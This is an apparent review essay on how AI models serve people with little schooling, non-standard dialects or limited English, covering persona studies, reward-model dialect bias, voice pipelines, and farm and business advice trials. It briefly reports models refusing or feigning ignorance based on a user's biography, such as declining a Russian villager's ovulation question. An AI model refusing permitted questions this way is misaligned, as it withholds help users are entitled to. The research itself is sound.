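In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on six models, the newest of which were Llama 4 and DeepSeek-R1. They first used biographies picked at random, most of which had nothing to do with the question. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 88% to 60%, while that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later model in the same family, fell only from 92.8% to 92.3%. The newer models' accuracy still fell on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropping from 53% to 44%.

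Many of these invented users were well educated. One model told an orthodontist that it could not answer a geography question because its knowledge was in dentistry. The researchers examined 2,000 cases in which the biography changed whether the answer was right. In 868, the model replied that it didn't know something it had answered without the biography, and in 565 it remarked that the question did not fit the person. Such mismatches probably explain part of the earlier result. Claude 3 Opus had declined to tell a user from a Russian village when ovulation occurs, giving as its reason that the question had nothing to do with fishing, cars or folk music. But they can't explain the 25-point gap between the two Iranians, who had the same hobbies.

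Akpinar and colleagues also tested three Claude models with biographies that implied different reading levels. Claude 3 Sonnet got 31% of the PubMedQA questions right for the lowest level and 41% for the highest. The gap shrank to about one point with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49% for the lowest level and 54% for the highest. The smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no significant differences by reading level. These biographies are a poor stand-in for adults who read with difficulty, because the example for the lowest level is "a young student".

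All of these figures come from runs in which the model had developer instructions to be an objective question-answering assistant. On SimpleQA, another factual test, a random biography changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy by 22% without those instructions and by 0.3% with them. Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy still changed by 58% with them. A developer can therefore remove much of the problem in a newer model with two sentences of instructions and no new feedback.

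Other tests have had mixed results. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that newer model families refused harmless requests less often than earlier ones, although newer versions of Google's open Gemma models did so more often. The choice of model affected these refusals more than the persona did. *Robust or Suggestible?* (2025) tested models on predicting the side effects of drugs. A medical version of Llama was more accurate for users with less education than for postgraduates, and ChatGPT-4o also did worse for highly educated users. Models evidently respond to irrelevant facts about a user, but little schooling is not always a disadvantage.

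People with little schooling rarely mention it, so the wording of their requests may matter more than any stated biography. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compared the two signals by asking two small open models to complete Wikipedia sentences on gender, race, religion and politics. Some prompts stated that the user was a Black, Singaporean or White man, while others gave the instruction in African American or Singaporean English with no biography. Stating that the user was Black raised refusals. Dialect wording cut refusals to almost zero and brought the answers slightly closer to the original text, but answers on sensitive topics were also more negative. The researchers suspect that safety training reacts to explicit identity words. The experiment shows that results from stated identities may not carry over to people who write differently, but it does not show how schooling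 affects refusals, because the dialect prompts had only one line in dialect and every user with a biography was a sales executive.

### Requests in less fluent English

*Lost in Translation*, by Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), is the largest experiment on wording. It introduces FABLE, a dataset of 190,911 English versions of writing requests, such as drafting an email or summarising an argument. The researchers had a model translate real requests that people had sent to chatbots in Chinese, producing several English versions of each at different levels of skill. For each version, they set a level from 1 to 4 for content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling, punctuation and layout). They then gave the same 5,000 versions to 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

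Another model graded each answer from 1 to 5. It saw a clean translation of the original request instead of the clumsy version given to the tested model, so it judged the answer against what the user had wanted. Each extra point of skill in one writing quality was associated with a grade 0.04 to 0.14 points higher, while making a model ten times larger was worth about 0.21 points. The effect of one point is small, but a person who writes poorly is usually weak in several ways at once. The regression left out one of the five qualities, organisation, because it overlapped too much with the others. If the effects of the remaining four add up as the regression assumes, the answer to a request at the lowest level on all four would score roughly 0.8 to 1.4 points lower than the answer to one at the highest.

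The AI judge is a weak point, because on a sample of 100 answers its scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the average of two human raters, who agreed with each other fairly well. The instructions for the lowest content level also called for vague or insufficient ideas, so some requests may have lost information needed to answer them. People who checked 100 translations gave them an average of 4.13 out of 5 for keeping the meaning, which suggests that the loss was usually small. A model can't supply a detail that the user left out but can ask for it. FABLE scores only the first reply, so it does not measure how well models recover in this way.

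Spelling and grammar mistakes in the requests hardly ever reappeared in the answers. Thin content, weak organisation and limited vocabulary did carry over, although the researchers checked this on only three models. Whether this carry-over harms the user depends on the task. Limited vocabulary is a drawback in a letter that should impress an employer, but plain words may help someone who wants to understand a pension rule. A judge that rewards rich vocabulary would give the plain explanation a lower score.

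FABLE covers people who can write a full request in Chinese but lack fluent English, not people who cannot write comfortably in any language. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) comes closer to covering them. It tested models on prompts written in the styles of invented people. Styles attributed to people without a high-school education lowered scores by up to 25%, across several models and tasks, and nine of the 14 personas with the worst results were in this group. These results depend on how accurately the invented styles match the way such people write.

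### Reward models and African American Language

The experiments described so far tested finished models, but Mire and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested the reward models that score answers during tuning. They studied African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. They took a public set of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and converted the text into African American Language using rules that speakers of the variety had checked. They measured how often 17 reward models still gave the preferred answer the higher score.

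All 17 reward models did worse on the converted text. The average drop was 4 percentage points, the largest was 7, and the difference was statistically significant for 12 of the models. In one case, a user asked for a partner's phone PIN. The reward model gave a higher score to a refusal when the request was in mainstream English, but to an answer that supplied a PIN when the request left out the verb "is".

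The reward models also gave answers converted into African American Language lower scores than the mainstream English originals, even when the prompt was in African American Language. Tuning with them would therefore push a model to reply in mainstream English. But the result changed when Mire and colleagues used pairs of texts that people had written, which weakens the evidence that reward models generally score the dialect lower. Nine reward models scored the African American Language version higher, six scored the mainstream version higher, and two showed no significant difference. Most of the human-written texts were social media posts with no prompt, a kind of text that reward models are rarely trained on. However, the rule-based conversions may have read unnaturally, and a reward model could have given them lower scores for that reason.

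Another limitation is that the researchers kept the original labels, assuming that the preferred answer stayed the same after conversion, and did not ask speakers of African American Language to choose. The 4-point drop therefore measures how much worse reward models predict other people's preferences when the wording is unfamiliar, rather than how well they predict what these speakers want.

### Which stage of training creates the gap

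Mire and colleagues found little African American Language in the preference datasets and offer this as a partial explanation for the drop in accuracy. But a reward model starts as a language model, so it also inherits any gaps in what that model learned from its original training text. Haq and Saldías cite work by Deas and colleagues in which African American Language made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training collections, partly because automatic quality and toxicity filters had removed it. The experiment on reward models cannot separate the two causes.

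Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, separated them in part by testing the same models at three stages of training: the base model before any tuning, after supervised fine-tuning (training to imitate example answers), and after preference tuning. They used open models built on Llama 2 and Mistral, each with about 7 billion parameters. The models had to guess the secret word from transcripts of recorded games in which one player gives hints and the other guesses. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English.

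The base models guessed correctly 5 to 8% of the time, with a gap of about one point between dialects. Supervised fine-tuning of Mistral raised accuracy by 29 points for American English, 20 for Nigerian and 15 for Indian. A second fine-tuned version gained 36, 28 and 20 points for the same dialects. Preference tuning changed accuracy much less, although in one model it produced a further significant gain for American English. After the full process, the gap between dialects was as large as 17 points.

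Fine-tuning may not have created the whole gap. The base models may already have understood American English better, but a model that is right 8% of the time can't be 17 points worse for one group than for another, so the difference couldn't appear in their scores until they had learned to follow instructions. The experiment also provides little evidence about the effect of human preferences, because three of the four preference-tuned models were trained on GPT-4's judgments. The fourth, Llama 2 Chat, was trained on human feedback, but Meta had not released the version from before preference tuning for comparison.

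Results across languages were better. On a reading-comprehension test in nine languages, the full process improved most scores and significantly lowered none. On a second test, where the model had to find the answer in a passage, two of the four chat models improved in most languages, while one got significantly worse in six of the nine. All four got worse in Bengali. Ryan and colleagues trace much of this to the example answers used in training. One of the improving models was meant to be an English assistant, but about 13% of its examples were in other languages, with only 71 in Bengali. The model that got worse in six languages had learned from examples that were 99.9% English.

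Another of their results bears on *Rejected Dialects*. A reward model called Starling ranked countries much as Americans do in opinion polls, but the language model tuned with it kept its base model's typical ranking. The tuning prompts probably contained few such questions, so the reward model's bias had little effect. Similarly, a reward model's poor handling of African American Language may have little effect on answers to requests in that dialect if the tuning prompts contain few of them. The language model's behaviour would then depend mainly on its earlier training.

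In a newer experiment, *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) controlled the training stages directly. They continued the original training of three small open models with about 20 million tokens (words and parts of words) from 18 varieties of English, then applied supervised fine-tuning and three methods of preference tuning. The extra text and the fine-tuning accounted for most of the change in scores on dialect tests. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, for example, identified dialects with 56% accuracy at first, 61% after the extra text and 65% after fine-tuning, and preference tuning then changed its accuracy by no more than one point. The pattern was less clear in the other two models, and Gemma got worse at identifying dialects.

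Preference tuning had a more visible effect on how the models wrote. When it targeted Indian or Northern British English, annotators usually found the output more dialectal than after tuning on all varieties together. But the method that scored highest on an automatic count of dialect features produced the output that AI judges found least dialectal, so the count was evidently a poor substitute for a speaker's judgment. The preference data was also artificial, because the preferred answer in each pair was made by applying dialect rules to the rejected one. Painter and colleagues had only two human annotators per dialect, and none was a dialect specialist.

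These two experiments suggest that accuracy gaps come mostly from training text and example answers, while preference data has more influence on style. This conclusion is tentative because neither experiment varied which people gave the preferences. A direct test would start with one fine-tuned model and one set of prompts and answers. Graduates and people who left school early would each compare the answers, with a spoken version of the task for those who needed it. The researchers would tune one copy of the model on each group's choices and have both groups judge the results. Any difference between the copies would come from the preference data, while any weakness they shared would come from earlier training or from the answers on offer. Another model, originally trained on more dialect text but tuned on the same preferences, would show how much the training text alone affects the results.

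### Whether stronger models close the gap

If most of the accuracy gap comes from earlier training, better general models might close it without feedback from the groups concerned. A stronger model can work out what a badly written request means and give everyone more correct facts. The progress between the two Claude models supports this. Even for users at the lowest reading level, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 51% of the biomedical questions correctly, more than the 40% Claude 3 Sonnet answered correctly when given no user biography.

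The evidence across languages is similar. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (2026) compared two old models on 100 health questions in Nepali, and accuracy rose from 26% with GPT-3.5 to 50% with GPT-4. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on engineering questions in Persian and English, and found no detectable difference in overall accuracy. Up to a fifth of the answers switched between right and wrong when the language changed, but each model answered only once in each language, so some switches may be ordinary variation between runs. The exam is also a favourable case, because the mathematics was identical in both versions and much of the technical vocabulary was the same.

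The remaining gaps between languages don't neatly follow wealth or schooling. In *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*, Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3 on short comprehension questions in 12 languages. None of the models did best in English. GPT-4o scored 92% in Catalan, which has relatively few speakers. All three models scored below 60% in Japanese, where native speakers scored 98%, and a shortage of feedback from poor communities cannot explain that result.

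Tests on harder, more local material give less support to the optimistic view. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) tested models on riddles from many communities. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 79% and GPT-5.5 solved 76%, and models adapted to a region had no extra advantage there, which suggests that general ability matters more than local tailoring. But even the strongest models struggled with riddles from the hardest communities. *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026) describes recent tests in which models still scored consistently lower on non-standard English, including one on Indian English and one on five under-represented dialects. FABLE includes several models from 2026, but it can't show whether the penalty for clumsy writing shrinks as models improve, because its main regression holds that penalty constant across model sizes.

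Answer quality also depends a lot on which model a person uses. In *CulturalRiddles*, most models outside the leading group solved fewer than 40% of the riddles, and none with 8 billion parameters or fewer solved more than about 10%. The Nepali study focused on GPT-3.5 because the free version of OpenAI's service mainly offered that model at the time. People with little money will often use free services or small models that run on cheap hardware, so improvements in the best models may reach them late.

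Some questions remain open even for users of the most capable models. In the Nepali comparison, 21 of the 50 or so accurate answers from GPT-4 were still not user-friendly, because they contained irrelevant phrases or words that do not exist. A stronger model would probably fix that, but not necessarily the two-group example, where the long text wins because most annotators like it. A better model would write a better long text. Models also understand Indian or Northern British English but reply in standard American English, and a developer could easily be wrong about whether speakers want replies in their own variety. Mire and colleagues cite a study by Finch and colleagues in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used it as less desirable and less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

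## AI services used by people who read little

The experiments on answer quality used written requests and answers. A person who cannot comfortably read or write usually speaks to an AI model or asks someone else to use it for them. Both routes add steps between the person and the model, and a mistake at any step can spoil the answer, however good the model is.

### From a spoken question to a spoken answer

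Most voice services link three programs. A speech recogniser turns the caller's speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud. When the model is weak in the caller's language, developers add a translation step before the model and another after it. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five services of this general kind in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. The language models in these services also draw on weather, soil and market data and on a library of vetted farming documents.

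Suppose each of the three programs is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent. The caller then gets a good answer in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of cases. Adding two translation steps of the same quality would lower this to 59%. For the three programs to produce a good answer 90% of the time, each would have to be right about 96.5% of the time.

In practice, errors at different stages are not independent, and a later stage sometimes corrects an earlier error. Ramjee, Meena and colleagues (2024), in *ASHABot*, built a WhatsApp chatbot on GPT-4 for community health workers in the Indian state of Rajasthan. One worker asked in Hindi about a newborn's slow breathing (*saans*), and the speech recogniser transcribed it as a question about a slow mother-in-law (*saas*). The model identified the likely mistake and answered the question about breathing. But when the recogniser transcribed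 BCG, the tuberculosis vaccine, as "BCC", the human supervisor who received the question ignored it because she thought it was about a vaccine she didn't know. Context can help correct a word that makes no sense, but it helps much less with a name, a number or a dose.

Errors also tend to fall on the same people. Imagine a speech recogniser that understands 98% of requests from four fifths of callers and 58% from the rest, who have a regional accent or call from noisy places. Its average is still 90%. If the other two stages are each right 90% of the time, the first group gets a good answer 79% of the time and the second group 47%, while the service as a whole averages 73%. Ameen, Islam and Aktar (2025) report in *KrishokBondhu* that their telephone adviser for Bengali-speaking farmers gave high-quality answers to 72.7% of pilot queries. That average could reflect equal service for everyone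 or very unequal service.

Each stage also takes time, and a caller who hears silence may hang up. Collis and colleagues reduced the delay by using servers inside the country and less audio, but could not make it consistently short. They also found speech recognition and translation hard to integrate for languages with little data. A farmer who speaks such a language and cannot read therefore has trouble with both written and spoken services.

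### Filling in a form by telephone

In *FormBharo*, Dalmia, Midha and Doshi (2026) measured how errors accumulate in a complete voice service. The service, also called FormBharo (Hindi for "fill the form"), lets a mother enrol in a health programme by answering questions over the phone. ARMMAN, an Indian nonprofit that runs mobile-health programmes for mothers and children, is piloting it with low-income, Hindi-speaking women in rural Maharashtra. Health workers now enrol these women one at a time. The paper cites a national survey in which more than half of women in the poorest fifth of the population could not read at all.

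A speech recogniser transcribes each answer, and a language model extracts the details the form needs, such as a date of birth. Ordinary code then checks them, for instance by requiring ten digits in a phone number, and chooses the next question. A second language model phrases that question, and a synthesiser speaks it. If an answer fails the check, the service asks again. After several failures, it skips the question or ends the call, depending on the form field.

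The researchers invented five mothers and gave them names and districts that are hard to spell. Five women who are native Hindi speakers recorded the mothers' answers in quiet and noisy places, near to and far from the microphone, and at different speeds. The researchers combined the 380 recordings into 960 simulated calls. The table shows the percentage of form fields that were correct at the end of a call for some of the 11 language models tested, with a perfect transcript and with two commercial speech recognisers.

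| Language model | Perfect transcript | Scribe v2 | Nova-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 92.5% | 87.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.95% | 89.4% | 84.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.7% | 93.0% | 84.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 99.6% | 58.7% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.4% | 90.1% | 84.4% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 92.8% | 91.8% | 83.4% |

With perfect transcripts, most of the models made almost no errors, so nearly all the loss came from speech recognition errors. Switching recognisers usually changed the result more than switching language models. GLM-5.1 lost 41 points with one recogniser and about 13 with the other. GPT-5.5 was the best at extracting single answers from clean text, but several cheaper models beat it on whole calls with real speech. The program code fixed some of the weaker models' mistakes. For example, Gemini 3 Flash sometimes returned a number in the wrong format, and the code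 corrected it every time.

These percentages measure accuracy per field, not per form. A caller answers between eight and eleven questions. At 92.5% per field, a ten-question form would be entirely correct only 46% of the time if errors were independent. Errors probably cluster in the worst recordings, which would make the share of fully correct forms higher. Even so, one wrong digit in a phone number can stop a mother from getting the calls she signed up for.

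FormBharo's callers cannot read over a form before handing it in, as a literate applicant can. Dalmia and colleagues instructed the service not to repeat answers back to callers, and scored a reply as faulty if it did. This keeps calls short, but it removes a caller's best chance of catching a mistake in how her name was recorded. The researchers acknowledge that callers would need ways to confirm or correct their details if the service were used more widely.

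Speed and price limited the choice of models. The researchers wanted the extraction model to finish within five seconds in 95% of turns and the reply model within four. They chose Gemini 3.5 Flash for extraction and GPT-5.4-mini for replies. GPT-5.4-mini answered within 3.4 seconds in 95% of turns and cost $0.0008 per turn. Claude Sonnet 4.6 replied correctly slightly more often (97.8% against 96.7%), but it took up to 5.1 seconds and cost 18 times as much. A short acknowledgement such as "all right" fills part of the wait.

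The speakers in the test read from scripts, while real callers hesitate and correct themselves. The researchers did not evaluate the synthetic voice, and they report no results from actual mothers. Speech is probably still the right medium if the recogniser is good. Dalmia and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which both low-literacy and literate users completed more tasks by speaking than by pressing keys, and another in which users preferred pressing keys when speech recognition was poor.

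### What a voice reveals

Some newer models process sound directly, without a transcript. This shortens the delay and avoids transcription errors, but it also gives the model information about the speaker's pitch, accent and intonation. Speakers cannot easily hide these cues, which listeners use to guess gender, age, ethnicity and social background.

*Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI* (Holtermann, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested how eight such models respond to a speaker's gender. It used 1,370 recordings in which a man and a woman of similar age and accent spoke the same words. For each recording, the model had to choose which of two terms better described the speaker, such as "logical" or "emotional", or "lawyer" or "legal assistant".

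Gemini Pro 2.5 showed the strongest bias. Its odds of choosing the stereotypically male profession were about 1.9 times as high for a man's voice as for a woman's, and the ratio for adjectives was 1.4. Three of the eight models showed no significant bias, and most of those could barely tell men from women, whereas Gemini Pro identified gender correctly 99% of the time. When the researchers asked for short profiles of two speakers who had said the same thing, Gemini Pro favoured words such as "analytical" and "authoritative" for men and "collaborative" and "engaging" for women.

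The researchers also gave the models the same words as text, attributed to someone with a typically male or female first name. Gemini Pro's odds ratio for professions fell to about 1.3, and most of the other models were also less biased with text. The comparison does not isolate the effect of sound itself, because a twelve-second recording may be a stronger sign of gender than a first name, but real callers also give the model that stronger sign when they speak.

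Pitch explains much of the effect. After Holtermann and colleagues electronically lowered the highest voices to the pitch of the lowest, Gemini Pro chose stereotypically female adjectives 47.1% of the time, almost the same as the 46.6% for naturally low voices. A service could therefore alter callers' pitch before the model processes the audio, although the researchers have not tested how this affects the quality of the model's answers.

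The experiment asked a model to label speakers. It did not test whether women get worse advice on questions such as how to treat a sick goat, and its speakers had British or American accents. It is still a reason for concern, because written biographies changed the accuracy of some models in the earlier experiments, and every caller's voice unavoidably reveals something about them. A direct test would ask a model the same farming questions in the voices of people with and without schooling.

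The older chain of three programs gives callers some protection from stereotypes based on their voices, because the language model receives only a transcript. The protection is incomplete because Hindi verbs often mark the speaker's gender and speech recognisers make more errors with some groups than with others. A developer who drops the transcript and gives the model the audio directly may serve callers with strong accents better but expose them to new stereotypes.

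Holtermann and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 US adults, half of them aged 60 or over. About a third said they would use chatbots more if they could talk to them. The researchers then asked whether people would avoid a voice system that inferred traits such as gender or ethnicity and used them to shape its replies. Among people who had never used a chatbot, 42.8% expressed strong concern, compared with 8.3% of daily users. Women were more hesitant than men.

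The researchers fear a cycle in which the people who worry least adopt voice services first, and their feedback then shapes the product. But the survey offers limited evidence about absent users, because every respondent was a native English speaker who completes written questionnaires online. It also cannot show whether people worry because they are unfamiliar with chatbots or avoid chatbots because they worry.

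### A trial of business advice in Kenya

Accuracy tests don't measure whether advice leaves people better off. To learn that, researchers need to compare people who receive the advice with similar people who don't, ideally by assigning it at random. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, did this with 640 small business owners in Kenya, whom they recruited through Facebook advertisements in 2023. Half got unlimited use of a GPT-4 adviser through WhatsApp, and the other half got a written business guide, which almost nobody used.

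The adviser communicated by text, with no human intermediary. It answered each question with three to five suggestions, and owners could type a number to get more detail on one of them. The researchers gave it some background on Kenyan businesses so that it would suggest a *chama*, an informal savings group, rather than venture capital to someone who needed capital.

Over the next two months, the researchers detected no average effect on revenue and profit. They had planned in advance to compare businesses that started above and below the median. In the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, businesses that started below the median did nearly 10% worse with the adviser than similar businesses without it, while those that started above the median may have done over 15% better. The evidence is stronger for harm than for benefit.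 After correcting for testing several effects, the p-value is 0.02 for the weaker businesses and 0.09 for the stronger ones.

The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. The average user received nearly two dozen suggestions. Weaker owners were especially likely to cut prices and spend on advertising, which can lower income and raise costs if the business doesn't need either. Stronger owners picked suggestions that suited their situation, such as another source of power during blackouts or a new detergent for a car wash. These findings come from an exploratory analysis of messages and survey answers, so they are less certain than the effects on income.

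The trial did not divide owners by schooling or report a separate result for the least educated, so its "weak performers" were not necessarily poorly educated. According to the online appendix by Otis and colleagues, 53% of owners had completed college, only 10% had never started it, and 36% already used ChatGPT at least once a week. GPT-4 is also an old model, and a newer one might make fewer poor suggestions. Even so, the trial shows that giving people the same advice can widen a gap between them, because each user still has to judge which suggestions to follow. Raters who compare two answers in an annotation task do not find out which suggestion would have made them lose money.

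### Farm advice by phone

Farmer.Chat is an AI adviser from Digital Green, a nonprofit that previously spread farming advice by video. Farmers can ask it questions by text, voice or photograph. The survey company 60 Decibels interviewed 450 Kenyan users by phone in July and August 2025, choosing them at random from people who had used the app at least once that year. Most were satisfied, and 96% said their farming had improved. Digital Green presents the findings on its website as "exceptional performance across key metrics".

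In 60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025), 51% of these users had been to a university or polytechnic, 12% had only primary schooling and 1% had no schooling. The report concludes that the app is not reaching the farmers with the lowest literacy. When asked which features were most useful, 80% of users chose text search and 19% chose voice search. A preference for text is unsurprising among people with this much schooling, and it reveals little about what farmers who cannot read would choose. But a developer who looked only at these figures might decide to spend less on voice.

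About two thirds of the surveyed farmers who remembered their last question said they had acted on the app's advice. 60 Decibels compared these actions with what the app had recommended and found a full or partial match in 49% of cases. This is better evidence than a satisfaction score, but without a comparison group it cannot show how many farmers would have done the same anyway. People who had tried the app and disliked it may also have been harder to reach by phone.

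Women made up 28% of the sample. They were more likely than men to have heard of the app through training sessions (42% against 15%) and to have changed how they farmed by using it (72% against 58%), though they were less likely to find all of the information easy to understand. In-person training may explain why more of them changed how they farmed. Several farmers complained that the app does not work without mobile data, whose cost matters most to the poorest.

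The app may also help people who never use it. In the month before the survey, 79% of users passed its advice on to others, and about a third of those users told more than ten people. Some of the people they told were probably farmers who read little. The app's logs do not include these people's reactions, so the reactions cannot affect later versions.

*Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025) registers a randomised trial, now under way, with about 3,000 participants in 600 villages in Nakuru County, Kenya. In half of the villages, staff help households install Farmer.Chat and give them some advice on phrasing questions. The researchers will measure farming knowledge, practices, harvests and income. The trial runs until March 2027, and its public registration mentions no separate analysis for farmers who cannot read. A good result would apply to the app with staff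 help, which may not be available when the service expands.

For now, the best evidence that phone advice can help poor farmers comes from a service that relied on human experts. *The impact of digital agricultural extension service* (2025) reports a trial with 13,675 rice farmers in Odisha, in eastern India. Access to the service improved farmers' knowledge and practices, raised yields modestly and made crop loss much less likely. The gains appeared mainly in areas hit by certain kinds of weather. The abstract gives no separate result for farmers who cannot read.

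*Customized digital advice can help farmers adapt and thrive*, a Devex article by the evaluators, describes how the service sends farmers weekly voice messages, such as a warning to harvest before heavy rain, and offers a hotline where local agronomists answer questions. In 2021 it reached 1.4 million farmers at $0.70 each per year. It now serves close to 7 million at about $0.15 each. A chatbot can answer a far wider range of questions, but only if people ask them. A farmer who receives a weekly message does not have to think of a question, write it down or know that a service could answer it, which were the main obstacles for the US non-adopters.

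### Knowing the disease and paying for the spray

The World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026) makes an optimistic case for "small AI", by which it means cheap tools that address specific local problems and run on basic smartphones. One example is MahaVISTAAR, a chatbot in the state of Maharashtra that accepts spoken questions, including in local dialects, and shows the source of each answer. People downloaded it more than 3 million times within a few months. A farmer in Uttar Pradesh says she used to depend on someone else when her crop had a problem, but can now photograph the crop and get advice at once.

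*An Agronomist in Every Pocket*, a December 2026 essay by Rhishi Pethe, describes a farmer in Kenya who asks an AI app in Kikuyu about her maize and sends a photograph. The app correctly identifies fall armyworm, a destructive caterpillar, and recommends a chemical spray that she cannot afford. She loses her crop even though every stage of the technology works.

The downloads and quotations from satisfied users in the World Bank's examples show that people want quick advice. This demand is plausible, since Pethe reports that government advisers reach only about 10% of farm households in India and that large farmers are 22 times as likely to get a visit as those with tiny plots. But downloads don't show whether harvests improved, and the World Bank's examples include no comparison with farmers who lacked the tools. Pethe's example of a farmer is hypothetical, so it illustrates a problem but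 doesn't show how common it is.

How much information helps a farmer depends on what it costs to act on it. Harvesting before a storm takes labour but no purchase, which may be one reason the Odisha service reduced crop losses. Spraying for armyworm takes cash in the week the caterpillars appear. A useful adviser would find out what the farmer can spend and start with the cheapest measure that works. Annotators who could easily afford the spray may not reward an answer that does this.

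Some services are starting to help users obtain money as well as information. The World Bank says the next step for MahaVISTAAR is to help farmers with tasks such as filling in forms for government payments. The tool would need to be much more accurate to do this, because a wrong entry in a benefit application can cost the applicant the payment, as FormBharo's designers recognise.

### People who type, read out and interpret

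Many people who read little will use AI through a health worker, a relative or a neighbour. ASHABot is a chatbot for India's Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs), women who each visit and advise a community of about 1,000 people. In 2024 Ramjee and colleagues gave it to 20 of them for 107 days. The workers could type or speak in Hindi, and the bot answered from official handbooks and other documents that doctors had checked. When it found no answer, it sent the question to a group of nurse-midwives who supervise the workers.

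The workers liked the bot. They could ask basic questions without being scolded, and could check complicated details such as the schedule for a contraceptive pill. Two doctors who reviewed samples before the launch rated accuracy at 94% and 85%. One worker used the bot to reassure two women who feared that a contraceptive injection would make them permanently infertile, and both came for the injection the next morning. The study did not measure patients' health or test the workers' knowledge, and it had no comparison group. The bot could not answer about 16% of medical questions, and the supervisors who served as its backup left 93% of these unanswered, because they were busy and some feared looking ignorant.

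Of the 18 workers the researchers interviewed, 15 had finished at least twelfth grade, though some found typing in Hindi difficult. Their patients, some of whom were less literate, are more likely to be absent users. The bot served them only through the worker, who decided which of their problems to ask about, worded the questions and explained the answers. This probably made the service safer, but in one case it blocked a correct answer. The bot advised taking iron tablets in the morning on an empty stomach, and the worker rejected this because she and her supervisor believed they should be taken at night after food.

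Intermediaries make a service usable, but they also change the record of what users want. Of the 1,761 messages from workers in the ASHABot logs, 1,040 (59%) were suggested questions that the worker tapped, 470 were voice messages, and 251 were typed. The workers said they would have struggled to formulate the suggested questions themselves, so the suggestions helped them learn. But a developer who counted topics in these logs would partly be counting topics the bot had suggested. For example, the workers had never heard of toxoplasmosis until the bot suggested a question about it.

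Workers asked some questions on behalf of people who do not appear in the logs. Colleagues outside the study asked workers to put questions to the bot for them, and one worker played an answer aloud to 16 or 17 others. The log shows only one user with one question. If the worker marks the answer as helpful, the rating reflects her view, not that of the colleague or patient who needed the information.

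Other questions never reached the bot. One worker typed a question about menstruation and deleted it because she thought the man who had introduced her to the service was writing the replies. Another wanted to ask about domestic violence but feared that somebody would trace the question to her and that the woman's family would suffer. The researchers read the logs but had kept the conversations from supervisors. A subject may draw few questions because nobody needs help with it, or because people are afraid to ask for help.

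People may speak differently when someone else is present, even if that person is silent. In *Voice-Based Chatbots for English Speaking Practice in Multilingual Low-Resource Indian Schools* (2026), a research facilitator was present whenever pupils used the chatbot. Several pupils said they would rather use it alone at home, and the researchers note that confidence and engagement might differ there. Recordings from such sessions may therefore not represent how pupils talk to a chatbot when no adult is present.

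Privacy protections can remove the same information. *HeyFriend Helper* (Juarez, Rai and colleagues, 2026) describes a web assistant built for low-income residents of Chicago and given to 25 people for four weeks. The site stored no names, addresses or device identifiers, only totals such as how often people clicked a button. This was sensible for people who may have reason to distrust record-keeping, but the totals cannot show whether users who read little wanted something different from the rest. The researchers also consulted a local agency to write 20 common questions with fixed answers, and told the assistant to repeat the answers word for word, so the researchers and the agency had decided what a good answer to these questions was before any resident asked.

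## Why technology projects for poor communities succeeded or failed

Governments, charities and companies brought new technology to poor communities long before AI chatbots existed, and researchers have measured the results of some of these projects over several years. Their findings matter for absent users because many proposed remedies for missing feedback assume that technology serves people better when they help shape it.

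One well-known explanation for failure in this field, often called ICT4D (information and communication technologies for development), comes from Richard Heeks, who studies information systems at the University of Manchester. He argues that every design rests on assumptions about its users, and that the further these assumptions are from local conditions, the more likely the project is to fail. He sorts the assumptions into seven categories: information, technology, processes, objectives and values, staff and skills, management, and other resources such as time and money.

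Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist who helped found Microsoft's research lab in India, argues that technology amplifies the capacity and intent that people and institutions already have. On this view, computers help a good school teach better but do little for a bad one. Giving everyone the same technology can therefore widen existing gaps.

Heeks's explanation suggests studying the users and adapting the tool or its surroundings, while Toyama's suggests first checking whether the school, clinic or farm service works, and spending the money on its staff if it doesn't.

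### Laptops in Peruvian schools

In 2005 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced One Laptop per Child, a plan to sell governments a rugged $100 laptop for children in poor regions. Governments ended up paying about $200 per laptop, when low-income countries spent about $48 a year on each primary-school pupil. The designers wanted every child in a school to own a connected laptop and expected children to learn by exploring and working together, but they said little about how teachers should use the laptops in lessons.

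Peru bought about 900,000 laptops through the One Laptop per Child programme, more than any other country. In *Technology and Child Development*, Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues (2012) tested the programme in small rural schools, using a lottery to assign 209 schools to receive laptops and 110 to go without. After about 15 months, computer access and use differed greatly between the two groups.

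| | Laptop schools | Comparison schools |
|---|---|---|
| Computers per pupil | 1.18 | 0.12 |
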